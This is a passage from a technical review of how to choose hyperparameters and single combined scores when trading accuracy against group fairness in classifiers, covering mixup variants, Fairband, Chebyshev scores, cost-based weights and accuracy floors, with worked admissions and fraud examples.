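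With rounding, a affects where the new points lie but not the proportion that get each label. Because the Beta(a, a) distribution is symmetric, t is above one half in half of all draws for any a, so if the source and target have different labels, about half of the new points get each label. A small a produces near-copies of the source examples or of their neighbours, while a large a concentrates the points near the midpoints, where two almost identical points can have opposite labels.

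As a approaches 0, subgroup mixup duplicates examples from the chosen subgroups, which can change the gap without any blending. A small a therefore has a different effect than in ordinary mixup, which becomes ordinary training as a approaches 0.

Blended labels can also reproduce bias in the data. In *ProxiMix*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman and two men with almost the same age, job and capital gains, where only the men are labelled high-income. A blend that is 80% the woman's record counts as female and mostly takes her low-income label, so it repeats the bias. To counter this, they combine the blended label with the labels of nearby examples, two-thirds of which are high-income in this case. They varied the balance between the two kinds of label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but kept a at 1 and used a single random seed.

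### The rule for choosing a

For each simulation, Navarro and colleagues used the value of a with the "highest sum of accuracy and fairness", where fairness is 1 − ΔDP. This unweighted sum can favor values of a that give up a great deal of accuracy to reduce ΔDP.

They simulated three kinds of imbalance, with five datasets for each, and trained random forests and small neural networks. In the first simulation, one group had 10 examples of each label and the other had 100. Mixing across labels within the small group made the random forest fairer without reducing its accuracy, whereas ordinary mixup was no fairer than the original data. In the second, both groups had 100 negative examples, but one had 60 positive examples and the other only 10. Mixing across groups improved the random forest's accuracy and fairness, but barely changed the neural network's fairness. In the third, one subgroup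 had 10 examples and the others had 200 each. Subgroup mixup again improved on the original data. For the neural network, Chuang and Mroueh's earlier method, Fair Mixup, produced a smaller fairness gap but reduced accuracy, whereas subgroup mixup did not reduce accuracy.

A simpler method in the comparison added copies of existing examples with the group switched. It scored well on fairness in all three simulations, but its accuracy fell to around 50%. Navarro and colleagues rejected it as impractical. In effect, they required a minimum accuracy when comparing methods, but not in their rule for choosing a.

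They also tested subgroup mixup on the records of 20,100 law students, using random forests to predict who would pass the bar exam. Mixing across labels among non-white students gave the fairest results of the methods they plotted. It was slightly less accurate than training on the original data but more accurate than ordinary mixup.

These results make a reasonable case that subgroup mixup can help, but they are little use for choosing a. Navarro and colleagues don't report which values they tried, which ones they chose, how many neighbours they used, or how the models scored at other values. A reader can't tell whether a mattered, or whether a slightly lower total would have come with much better accuracy. They also don't state which data they used to calculate the total. The scores they plot come from unseen test data. If they chose a on the same data, those scores are too optimistic,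 and the methods with an a to tune had an advantage over the others.

Another problem is that the printed formula for the gap omits the absolute value. It subtracts the average prediction in group 1 from the average in group 0, so the gap can be negative. Suppose the college codes its second group as 0 and its first as 1. For Model Q, the gap is then 0.24 − 0.54 = −0.30, and F is 1.30 instead of 0.70. A search that maximised A + F would favour models that admitted even fewer people from the second group. The omission is probably a slip, because the text treats a gap of zero as the goal, but an implementation still needs the absolute value.

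### Fair Mixup

In Fair Mixup, Chuang and Mroueh use blended examples only to calculate a penalty, and the model still learns to classify from the original examples. Each blend combines the features of one random person from each group, with weight t on the person from the first group. If μ(t) is the model's average score over all such pairs, then μ(1) is the first group's average score and μ(0) is the second group's, so the score gap is |μ(1) − μ(0)|.

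A direct penalty on the gap depends only on these two ends. Fair Mixup penalises all the movement between them:

R = ∫₀¹ |dμ/dt| dt

Training then minimises the classification loss plus λR. Suppose both groups have an average score of 0.4, but the half-and-half blends average 0.7. The score gap is zero, but R is at least 0.6, because the average rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.3. R can never be smaller than the gap, so reducing R to near zero also closes the gap. For deeper networks, the method can blend the network's internal representations of two people instead of their raw features, which worked better on photographs of faces.

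Chuang and Mroueh draw one t for each batch of training examples, with a = 1. This makes the draw uniform, so every part of the path gets the same weight, as it does in the integral. Any other a would give more weight to the ends or the middle. A model whose scores changed mostly where the algorithm rarely sampled could then have a large gap but only a small penalty. The setting to tune in Fair Mixup is therefore λ.

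They trained models with a range of λ and plotted average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, against ΔDP or ΔEO. The plots show how much average precision is lost with each reduction in the fairness gap, without adding the two scores. However, the researchers selected models by "performance on the validation set" and did not specify how that performance combined precision and fairness.

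Fair Mixup outperformed a direct penalty only on test data, because on the training data the direct penalty minimised the same quantity that was being measured. On census data, averaged over ten training runs, the advantage was clear for ΔDP but small for ΔEO. The ΔEO advantage mostly disappeared when Chuang and Mroueh measured gaps in decisions at nine thresholds instead of gaps in average scores, although Fair Mixup remained ahead where the gaps were small. The evidence for Fair Mixup is therefore stronger for demographic parity than for equalized odds.

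### A combined score for many groups

In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested ordinary mixup and Fair Mixup on a much larger scale. Each of their 80 tasks was to predict employment or income in one of ten American states in one of four years. They compared 13 training methods on up to 81 overlapping groups defined by race and disability.

The fairness measure is based on calibration. A model is well calibrated for a group if its scores match the outcomes. For example, among the members it gives a 60% to 70% chance of being employed, the average score should be close to the share who have jobs. The group's violation is the largest gap between these two numbers in any band of scores. Multicalibration requires a small violation in every group.

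Their combined score is the average of two percentages, the rise in balanced accuracy and the fall in the worst group's violation, both relative to ordinary training. The table gives some of the results for employment with all groups included. The last column gives the score recalculated from the averages in the two columns after the method's name.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Worst-group violation | Printed score | Recalculated score |
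|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.37 | 0.674 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixup | 81.64 | 0.628 | +2.89 | +2.97 |
| Fair Mixup (ΔDP penalty) | 81.98 | 0.715 | −3.41 | −3.28 |
| Post-processing | 82.14 | 0.559 | +8.31 | +8.39 |
| Mixup and post-processing | 81.57 | 0.526 | +10.36 | +10.49 |

Post-processing here means adjusting each group's scores band by band, using a held-out quarter of the training data. The small differences between the last two columns are expected, because Halevy and colleagues calculated percentages for each dataset before averaging them.

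The winning score of +10.36 comes entirely from better calibration. The worst group's violation fell by 22%, but balanced accuracy also fell, by 0.8 percentage points (1.0%), so the score does not represent a 10% gain in general quality. A positive score also doesn't show that a method is worth using. Mixup on its own has a positive score, but post-processing on its own is better on both measures.

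Accuracy counts for little in the combined score. For example, a model could give each person only the employment rate for people of their race and disability status. With enough test data, its violation would be zero in every group. Its balanced accuracy could be as low as 50%, a fall of 39%, but its combined score would still be about +30, nearly three times the winner's.

Halevy and colleagues' search for Fair Mixup settings was also limited. They tried 24 combinations of the number of score bands, the number of groups in the penalty, and λ, which could be 0.25 or 0.5. They ran the search, which took more than a week, only on data from California in 2022, and reused the best combination for the other 39 datasets of each task. They chose the settings by the average violation across groups but reported the violation in the worst group, which can be high even when the average is low. They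 did not tune a, which they fixed at 1 as Chuang and Mroueh had done.

Halevy and colleagues mainly conclude that ordinary mixup usually helps and Fair Mixup usually hurts. The earlier results for Fair Mixup concerned two groups and a different kind of fairness, so they don't contradict this conclusion. Halevy and colleagues also found that Fair Mixup helped when they predicted employment and considered only one group, disabled people. They tested only two values of the penalty weight λ, so a different value might have done better.

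Some of the other scores are hard to rely on because they don't match the paper's own averages. When the groups include only the larger racial groups, the reported score for mixup on employment is +3.11. But average balanced accuracy falls from 82.37 to 81.64 and the average violation only from 0.639 to 0.638, which gives a score of about −0.4. For disabled people alone, the reported score is −23.20, and the averages again give about −0.4. Averaging percentages across datasets can give a different answer from comparing averages, but differences this large suggest an error in one of the tables, which readers could not have spotted from the combined scores alone.

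### A procedure for choosing a

None of these fairness studies reports both accuracy and a gap between groups at several values of a, so a developer who wants to know the effect of a has to measure it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair-CDA*, argue that adjusting the Beta distribution is not an easy way to control mixup. Their own method changes only the features most closely related to group membership, and they tune the maximum size of the change. But their search method also suits a. They first tried 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to find the useful range, then did 20 more runs within it to plot the trade-off.

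A reasonable first grid for a is no mixup, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30. This covers nearly the whole range that worked for Zhang and colleagues, from photographs with clean labels to data with mostly random labels. The values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale because equal steps would waste runs on large values of a, where each step changes little. Going from 0.1 to 1 cuts the standard deviation of t from 0.46 to 0.29, while going from 10 to 11 cuts it only from 0.109 to 0.104.

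The run without mixup is essential, and the developer has to set it up separately because Beta(0, 0) is not a usable distribution. Suppose the college's weak, medium and strong settings were a = 0.3, 3 and 30. The weak setting has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.40. If ordinary training had the same accuracy and a gap of 0.38, it would dominate the weak setting, and the college would learn that a little mixup had slightly widened the gap. The ordinary model needs proper tuning too. Tan and colleagues, whose benchmark included mixup, found that many methods for reducing bias do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

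Subgroup mixup also needs a comparison run that duplicates examples from the source and target subgroups in the same numbers without blending them. If this run does as well as the best value of a, the benefit comes from rebalancing the data, not from mixing. The developer should also keep the subgroups, the number of neighbours and the number of new points the same throughout the sweep over a. Varying the number of new points calls for a second sweep.

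The developer should split the data first and create blends only from the training part, because a blend made with a validation example would leak information about it into training. Ma and colleagues follow this rule, and measure both error and the gap on real examples only. Training should either run for the same length for every a or stop according to the same rule, based on the validation data.

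Each value of a needs several runs with different random seeds, since the seed affects the network's starting parameters, the pairs and the values of t. Using the same seeds and data splits for every a makes the comparison fairer. Chuang and Mroueh used ten runs, as did Halevy and colleagues. Ten runs at each of the seven grid points would mean training 70 models. If that is too many, three runs each will usually be enough to rule out the worst values, and the developer can use the remaining runs on the other values. Repeated runs don't remove the error that comes from having a small validation set, which has to be dealt with separately.

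For every run, the developer should record accuracy and, for each group, the share of positive decisions, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The developer can later calculate ΔDP or either version of ΔEO from these rates without retraining. Unlike an absolute gap, the rates also show which group is at a disadvantage.

Keeping the results for every value tested can reveal sudden changes. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* charts accuracy and ΔDP across a range of penalty weights on census data. Accuracy was highest at the smallest weight, 0.0001, and fairness was best at 0.05, but doubling the weight to 0.1 made fairness much worse. Increasing a could also make fairness worse, since nothing guarantees that the gap shrinks steadily.

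After the first pass, the developer can add values wherever either score changes quickly, and extend the grid if the most promising value is at one end. The developer should then choose between the remaining candidates using a rule they set before seeing the results.

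## Choosing weights, scales and other single scores

An automatic search has to rank every candidate, so it needs a single number for each one. How that number is calculated determines how much accuracy the search will give up for a given gain in fairness. This trade-off depends on the units of the two scores as well as their weights, so one goal counts for more even when the weights are equal.

### Differences and ratios

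Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants in one age group and 6% in another. Its fairness score is 0.96 if we calculate it as one minus the difference between the two rates, but 0.33 if we divide the smaller rate by the larger. The table compares this invented model, U, with another, V, which catches fewer frauds but treats the groups more alike.

| Model | Recall | False positive rates | F (difference) | Total | F (ratio) | Total |
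|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.70 | 2% and 6% | 0.96 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| V | 0.60 | 4% and 5% | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

With equal weights in both scores, U wins when the score uses the difference in false positive rates, and V wins when it uses their ratio. If every false positive rate is 6% or less, the difference cannot exceed 0.06, so recall determines the result of nearly every comparison. The ratio can take any value from 0 to 1 even when the rates are this low, so fairness has far more influence on the score.

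A ratio depends on whether the bank counts rejections or acceptances. If it rejects 2% of honest applicants in one group and 6% in the other, the ratio is 0.33. If it counts the 98% and 94% it accepts, the ratio for the same decisions is 0.96. Ratios also become unstable near zero. Rates of 0% and 0.5% have a ratio of zero, even though they differ by one applicant in 200. According to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), the researcher Žliobaitė advised against ratios because they are harder to interpret.

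Whether a high or low ratio is harmful also depends on what the model predicts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluated models in eight domains, including bar exam results and loan default. For the bar exam, a ratio below 0.8 means that the model predicts a pass less often for minority applicants. For loan default, a ratio above 1 is harmful, so a search that maximised the raw ratio would favour lending models that predict more defaults in the minority group. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger avoids this, but hides which group is worse off.

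The paper also treats a difference in positive rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, by convention. Rates of 2% and 6% pass that test but fail the 80% rule. A difference works better when the harm depends on how many people the model treats differently. A ratio works better for rare outcomes, where tripling someone's risk matters even if the risk stays small.

### Rescaling the scores

A common response to mismatched units is to stretch each score over the range of the candidates:

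rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on privacy in video surveillance, rescales its detection score this way. For the college, accuracy ranges from 0.70 to 0.90 and F from 0.60 to 0.90. The last two columns show the totals after adding one failed training run to the comparison.

| Setting | Rescaled A | Rescaled F | Total | Adding a run with A = 0.50, F = 0.60 | Adding a run with A = 0.70, F = 0.30 |
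|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Strong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

All three settings dominate both failed runs, so nobody would choose either run. Yet adding the inaccurate run breaks the tie in favour of the strong setting, and adding the unfair run breaks it in favour of the weak one. This happens because a bad run widens the range of one score, which shrinks the differences between the good candidates on that score.

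*Only Whats Necessary* discards dominated settings before it rescales, which removes this problem. But on the remaining frontier, the most accurate setting and the fairest one each total exactly 1, however good they are. Equal weights can then only show whether some setting in between does better than the line joining the two.

Fixed reference points are safer because new candidates can't move them. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, compare each candidate with a model trained without a fairness penalty, which has accuracy A₀ and some initial gap:

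accuracy loss = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − 0.5)

remaining gap = gap / initial gap

They choose the candidate with the lowest weighted average of the two. If the weak setting is the college's reference, the equally weighted averages are 0.50 for weak, 0.45 for medium and 0.375 for strong, so the college would choose strong. But the 0.5 in the formula is a judgement about the lowest reasonable accuracy. The college could argue for 0.65, the accuracy it would get by rejecting everyone. Medium and strong would then both average 0.525, so it would choose weak, which still averages 0.50.

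The choice of 0.5 matters in the kidney study. Only about 4% of the 67,901 patients developed kidney failure, so a model that flagged nobody would be about 96% accurate and have no gap in true positive rates. It would beat the reference model on both measures in Nakamoto and colleagues' score. One comparison method came close to flagging nobody, with an accuracy of 0.96 and gaps that round to zero. It scored higher than all of Nakamoto and colleagues' own models, but it found only 14% of the patients who developed kidney failure, and they rightly judged it unsuitable.

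Even after rescaling, a few extreme values can dominate. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) therefore replaces scores with ranks. The paper tests this on a public leaderboard of 2,148 language models, giving equal weight to performance and carbon emissions. With a plain sum, the selected model was in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for emissions. With ranks, it was in the top 18% for both.

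However, ranks discard the size of each difference, and they also depend on which other settings are compared. The college's three settings tie on combined rank. If the college trained three near-copies of the strong setting, each slightly worse on both scores, the weak and medium settings would each fall three places on fairness, and the strong setting would have the best combined rank.

*E Pluribus Unum* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating recommender systems, instead estimates the exchange rate by fitting a line through the non-dominated models. For the college, F falls by 1.5 units along this line for each unit of accuracy gained, which corresponds to w = 0.60. All three settings then score between 0.776 and 0.780. The scores are close because this weight comes from the trade-off among the available models. The line doesn't show how much F the college should be willing to give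 up for accuracy.

### Fairband's fixed and adaptive weights

Cruz and colleagues built the combined score into the search. Their method, Fairband, drops weak settings in stages as it increases the training data. Like Hyperband, it runs five separate contests. The widest starts with 81 settings on about 1% of the data, and the others start with 34, 15, 8 and 5 settings on about 4%, 11%, 33% and 100%. Running several contests hedges between trying many settings and testing each one thoroughly. The method assumes that a setting with a better trade-off on a small sample will usually have a better trade-off on a larger one too.

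In the bank-fraud experiments, performance was again measured by recall, and fairness by the ratio of false positive rates between age groups. The default weight was w = 0.5. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, that this weight treats a unit of one measure as equal to a unit of the other.

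Their alternative recalculates the weight at every stage from the settings still in the contest:

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance)

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so w lies between 0 and 1. If mean fairness is 0.60 and mean recall is 0.30 early in the search, then w = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65, and recall gets more weight than fairness. If later models, trained on more data, average 0.50 for fairness and 0.60 for recall, w falls to 0.45. For the final choice, Fairband calculates one weight from the averages over all the settings it sampled.

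The rule favours whichever measure has the lower average, which helps the search explore, but it is hard to defend as a way to choose a model. Cruz and colleagues want to allow for the two measures having different ranges, but the rule uses their averages, which don't show how much each measure varies. If recall varied only from 0.90 to 0.92 and fairness from 0.20 to 0.80, with averages in the middle, w would be about 0.30, so the rule would give most of the weight to fairness, which already varies thirty times as much. The weight also depends on how fairness is scored. When false positive rates are a few per cent, fairness scores based on differences are high, while those based on ratios are often low. Switching from ratios to differences would therefore raise w with no change in the models.

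Cruz and colleagues also tested FairTPE, which uses a fixed weight of 0.5. FairTPE models which hyperparameter values appear among the best and worst settings so far, then tries new settings that resemble the best. The researchers ran each search 15 times with the same computing budget. These are the average results on the test data, in per cent.

| Search | Fraud recall | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
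| Hyperband | 68.4 | 35.2 | 103.6 |
| Fairband, fixed weight | 52.6 | 81.3 | 133.9 |
| Fairband, adaptive weight | 64.0 | 74.2 | 138.2 |
| TPE | 68.5 | 33.7 | 102.2 |
| FairTPE | 59.2 | 80.0 | 139.2 |

Adaptive Fairband and FairTPE have almost the same total, but adaptive Fairband catches about five more frauds in every hundred, while FairTPE spreads wrongful rejections more evenly across age groups. If the best-treated age group had a false positive rate of 4%, the worst-treated group would have a rate of 5.0% under FairTPE and 5.4% under adaptive Fairband. Only the difference in recall was statistically significant.

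The fixed-weight version searched for the best equally weighted total, but its total is lower than the adaptive version's. So its low recall can't be due to the weight alone. In the 2020 experiments on the same fraud problem, the two versions scored almost the same, with recall of 62.1 and 62.6 and fairness of 72.9 and 74.9. The advantage of adaptive weights therefore seems unreliable.

Cruz and colleagues summarise the adaptive result as 111% fairer and 6% worse than Hyperband. Both figures are relative changes:

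74.2 / 35.2 − 1 = 1.11

64.0 / 68.4 − 1 = −0.06

FairTPE's 137% and 14% come from the same calculation with TPE as the baseline. A relative change looks large when the starting value is low. In percentage points, adaptive Fairband gained 39.0 in fairness and lost 4.4 in recall. Its shortfall from a perfect fairness ratio fell by 60%, from 64.8 to 25.8 percentage points, while missed frauds rose by 14%, from 31.6 to 36.0 per hundred. All of these figures describe the same two averages, but the trade-off looks much less favorable when described as 60% less unfairness and 14% more missed frauds.

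### Chebyshev scores

A sum lets a large gain on one goal hide a large loss on the other. Chebyshev scoring looks only at the worse of the two. The developer names an ideal point, measures how far each setting falls short of it on each goal, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and picks the setting whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of A = 1 and F = 1, the quantity to minimise is

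max(w(1 − A), (1 − w)(1 − F))

With equal weights, the common factor of 0.5 makes no difference to the ranking, so the table leaves it out.

| Setting | Accuracy shortfall | Fairness shortfall | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The medium setting has the lowest Chebyshev score, although no weighted sum could select it. On a chart of the two scores, settings with equal Chebyshev scores lie along a right-angled corner instead of the straight line that a weighted sum gives, and a corner can reach points where the frontier curves inward. Wei and Niethammer point out that every model on the frontier minimises the Chebyshev score for some choice of weights.

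The converse is not true, because two settings with the same larger shortfall tie even if one is better on the other goal. ParEGO, a widely used search method, breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum. *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer, 2026) gives 0.05 as a typical multiplier. ParEGO also draws new random weights as it searches, so it explores many trade-offs, and somebody still has to choose among the results.

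The medium setting's win depends on the ideal point. No classifier can reach (1, 1) in the college's data, since a perfectly accurate one has an F of 0.60. A developer might prefer an ideal point made of the best value observed on each goal. For the three settings, this point is (0.90, 0.90), and medium still wins. If the comparison includes the model that rejects everyone, the best observed F rises to 1. The larger shortfall is then 0.40 for weak, 0.26 for medium, 0.20 for strong and 0.25 for rejecting everyone, so strong wins.

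Chebyshev scores are as sensitive to scale as sums are. Wei and Niethammer found it crucial to standardise the two objectives before training neural networks with these scores. Even then, many different weights led to nearly identical models, and most of the models were dominated. Of 1,500 networks trained to predict income with sex as the sensitive attribute, 44 were on the frontier for their main measure. They attribute most of this to imperfect training, which isn't a problem for a developer who is only choosing among finished models.

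Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)*, object that Wei and Niethammer's approach assumes, without justification, that the objectives add up to a constant. This objection seems mistaken, because the formula doesn't need that assumption. A better reason for caution is that *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) compared the two kinds of score in training and found that weighted sums did slightly better in general. The ability to reach dents helps only when the frontier has dents that contain useful trade-offs.

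*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also starts from an ideal point, but picks the frontier model closest to it, which is meant to favour neither goal. For the college, the straight-line distances from (1, 1) are 0.412, 0.328 and 0.316, so strong narrowly beats medium. Even with the same ideal point and equal weights, the winner depends on how the developer measures distance.

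### Products and harmonic means

Products and harmonic means penalise imbalance less severely than Chebyshev scores. *mFARM* (2025), on clinical decision support, uses the harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness score, 2AF/(A + F), so a model must do well on both to score highly. If the score is a product, multiplying all the fairness scores by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

Both the product and the harmonic mean can favor a model that rejects everyone. The college's strong setting has a product of 0.63 and a harmonic mean of 0.7875, while rejecting every applicant gives 0.65 and 0.7879. Both formulas give a low result when either score is near zero, but a model that always predicts the more common of two labels avoids this because its accuracy is at least one half. As with the plain sum, replacing accuracy with recall helps.

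### Weights from stated costs

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, gives a general argument for weighted sums. Suppose the college can either flip a coin between the weak and strong settings or use a single model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an F of 0.75. Both options have the same expected accuracy and the same expected F. Someone who cared only about accuracy, or only about F, would therefore be indifferent between them, assuming that equal gains in that score matter equally to them. Kinney's principle is that the college should then be indifferent too. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, an overall score that always respects this principle must be a weighted sum. Chebyshev scoring violates the principle, because the larger shortfall is 0.25 for the single model and averages 0.35 for the coin flip.

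The argument depends on that principle, which a cautious college could reject. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that we may have good reason to avoid a gamble that could leave one party very badly off. Kinney replies that this concern applies to real people, not to measures of accuracy and fairness. His reply is less convincing when a fairness measure represents what happens to a real group.

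Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support adding raw scores with equal weights. Kinney adds utilities, which measure how much each level of accuracy or fairness is worth. Closing the last few points of a gap may be worth less than closing the first few. Kinney also leaves the weights to deliberation.

Stated costs give that deliberation something concrete to work with. Suppose each wrong decision costs the college c, there are N applicants, and the college would pay p to narrow the gap by one percentage point. Then

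total cost = Nc(1 − A) + 100p × ΔDP

w = Nc / (Nc + 100p)

With 400 applicants, c = $1,000 and p = $2,000, w is 400,000/600,000, or 0.67. The weak setting costs $120,000, medium $132,000 and strong $140,000, so weak is the cheapest. The college doesn't need to know p exactly to choose between weak and strong. Strong makes 80 more errors than weak, which cost $80,000, and narrows the gap by 30 points, so it becomes cheaper than weak only if a point is worth more than $2,667. The college can discuss that figure more easily than the equivalent weight of 0.60.

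If admitting someone who fails is worse than rejecting someone who would pass, the college should replace the accuracy term with a separate penalty for each type of error. The score can also include expenses. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) helps organisations choose among several models and human experts by combining accuracy and group gaps with the price of querying each model.

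In the fraud results, the models from adaptive Fairband approved 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants than those from Hyperband. They also missed 4.4 more frauds per hundred, which is roughly 37 a month, because the data hold about 500,000 applications over six months and about 1% are fraudulent. Cruz and colleagues limited the overall false positive rate to 5%. If both models were at that limit, they wrongly rejected about the same number of applicants in total, so adaptive Fairband must have wrongly rejected about 411 more younger applicants a month. The bank would then be accepting 37 extra frauds a month in order to spread its wrongful rejections more evenly among age groups. That may well be worth the money, but a total of 138.2 or an improvement of 111% doesn't help the bank decide.

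### Testing other reasonable weights

Costs are rarely exact, so the developer should find out how far the weight can move before the choice changes. For a weighted sum, a more accurate model 1 and a fairer model 2 tie at

w = (F₂ − F₁) / ((F₂ − F₁) + (A₁ − A₂))

The more accurate model wins above this value and the fairer one wins below it. The table shows the resulting ranges for the college.

| Rule | Strong wins | Medium wins | Weak wins |
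|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w below 0.60 | never | w above 0.60 |
| Weighted sum after rescaling to the observed range | w below 0.50 | never | w above 0.50 |
| Chebyshev, ideal (1, 1) | w below 0.46 | w from 0.46 to 0.67 | w above 0.67 |

If the people responsible consider any w from 0.70 to 0.90 reasonable, all three rules choose the weak setting. If their range is 0.50 to 0.70, the choice depends on the weight and the rule, so a single score isn't enough to decide. In the fraud results, if we treat the averages as single models, FairTPE scores highest for w between 0.16 and 0.55, and adaptive Fairband scores highest for w between 0.55 and about 0.88. Above that, an ordinary random search, with a recall of 68.1 and a fairness of 45.0, scores higher than adaptive Fairband. A bank would therefore prefer a search that ignored fairness only if it valued a point of recall more than about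 seven times as much as a point of the fairness ratio.

Published studies often give one set of weights without such a test. For example, *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) uses weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for a performance score and two fairness measures in an illustration on law school admissions. Stating the weights lets others question them, but readers also need to know whether weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would have selected a different model.

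Nakamoto and colleagues tested ten weights with each of three ways of summarising the gaps for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. The 30 resulting scores led to only five sets of penalties, and with one of the summaries, all ten weights led to the same set. One selected model kept accuracy at 0.95 and reduced the average gap from 0.07 to 0.01, but left a gap of 0.10 for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample. Another removed that gap but lowered accuracy to 0.90 and the share of kidney failures it found from 0.38 to 0.31. The method of combining the groups can therefore matter more than the weight, and should be tested in the same way.

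*Fairness without Regret* (2019) uses this kind of uncertainty to make decisions fairer. In its invented admissions example, a weight of 0.5 in the admission score admits two men, while any weight between 0.25 and 0.375 admits a man and a woman. If nobody can justify one weight over another within the reasonable range, an organisation can choose the fairest of the outcomes that those weights allow. But it has to set the range before choosing an outcome, or a developer could widen the range until it included the preferred result.

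Testing other weights on finished models takes no extra training. Nakamoto and colleagues chose their penalty weights by random search partly because they could then apply all 30 scores to the same candidates. With Fairband, the weight also determines which settings continue past the early stages, so a setting that would score best under another weight may never have been fully trained. A proper test of other weights therefore requires repeating the search with weights from both ends of the range.

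## Setting a limit on one goal and optimising the other

People who can't agree on how much accuracy a point of fairness is worth may still agree on the lowest accuracy or the largest fairness gap they would accept. A developer can then set an accuracy floor and choose the fairest setting that meets it, or set a gap ceiling and choose the most accurate setting that doesn't exceed it.

If the college requires an accuracy of at least 0.80, it rules out the strong setting and chooses medium, which has a smaller gap than weak. If it instead requires a gap of at most 0.10, only the strong setting qualifies. The table shows which limits lead to each choice if the college also considers the model that rejects everyone.

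| Choice | A | ΔDP | Accuracy floor | Gap ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.40 | above 0.80, up to 0.90 | 0.40 or more |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.26 | above 0.70, up to 0.80 | 0.26 to just under 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.10 | above 0.65, up to 0.70 | 0.10 to just under 0.26 |
| Reject everyone | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 or less | under 0.10 |

No weighted sum selects the medium setting, but a limit on either goal can. For each model on the frontier, there is an accuracy floor that selects it. If the college sets the floor at that model's own accuracy, no other model that meets the floor can have a smaller gap, because it would then dominate a frontier model. The developer only has to break ties by choosing the more accurate of two models with the same gap.

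By setting an accuracy floor of 0.80, the college agrees in advance to accept up to 40 more wrong decisions per 400 applicants than the weak setting makes. It learns only after training how much the gap shrinks, in this case from 0.40 to 0.26. If it sets a ceiling on the gap instead, it doesn't know until after training how many more wrong decisions it will have to accept. With a ceiling of 0.10, the number is 80.

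A limit still implies a price for narrowing the gap, which the college can calculate afterwards. If each wrong decision costs $1,000, moving from weak to medium costs about $2,860 for each percentage point cut from the gap. If the college would pay only $2,000 per point, it has set its accuracy floor too low.

### Two published rules

In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) compared their training method with ten others, including ordinary training. They plotted the trade-offs and also reported the smallest fairness gap each method reached while keeping at least 95% of the ordinarily trained model's accuracy. To measure the gap, they took the largest difference between groups in accuracy on each class and averaged it over the classes.

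If the weak setting is the college's ordinary model, the 95% rule sets a minimum accuracy of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Neither the medium nor the strong setting reaches it, so the college keeps the weak setting and its gap of 0.40. The rule is still looser than it sounds, because it would let the error rate rise from 10% to 14.5%. For an ordinary model with 98% accuracy, the minimum is 93.1%, so the error rate could more than triple.

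A tolerance on errors avoids this. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used one on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Their models predict a suitability score between 0 and 1, so they measured the average error in the score instead of accuracy. For fairness, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between men's and women's predicted scores, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They chose each model in four steps:

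1. For each of several fairness weights from 0 to 5, run 50 trials and keep the setting with the lowest value of error + weight × divergence.
2. Discard the dominated settings.
3. Discard any setting whose error exceeds (1 + δ) times the error at a weight of zero.
4. Choose the remaining setting with the lowest divergence, retrain it on all the training data, and test it once.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys set the tolerance δ at 30% for CVs with the original biographies and 10% for versions without names, pronouns and titles. They chose a higher tolerance for the original biographies because those reveal gender more strongly. That explains why a fair model would need to lose more accuracy, but it doesn't show that an employer could accept the loss.

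Step 1 keeps only the setting with the best weighted sum for each weight, so a setting in a dent in the trade-off curve, like the college's medium setting, never reaches step 3. Keeping all 50 trials would fix this without running any more. The results also omit the error at a weight of zero, so readers can't tell how much of the tolerance each chosen model used.

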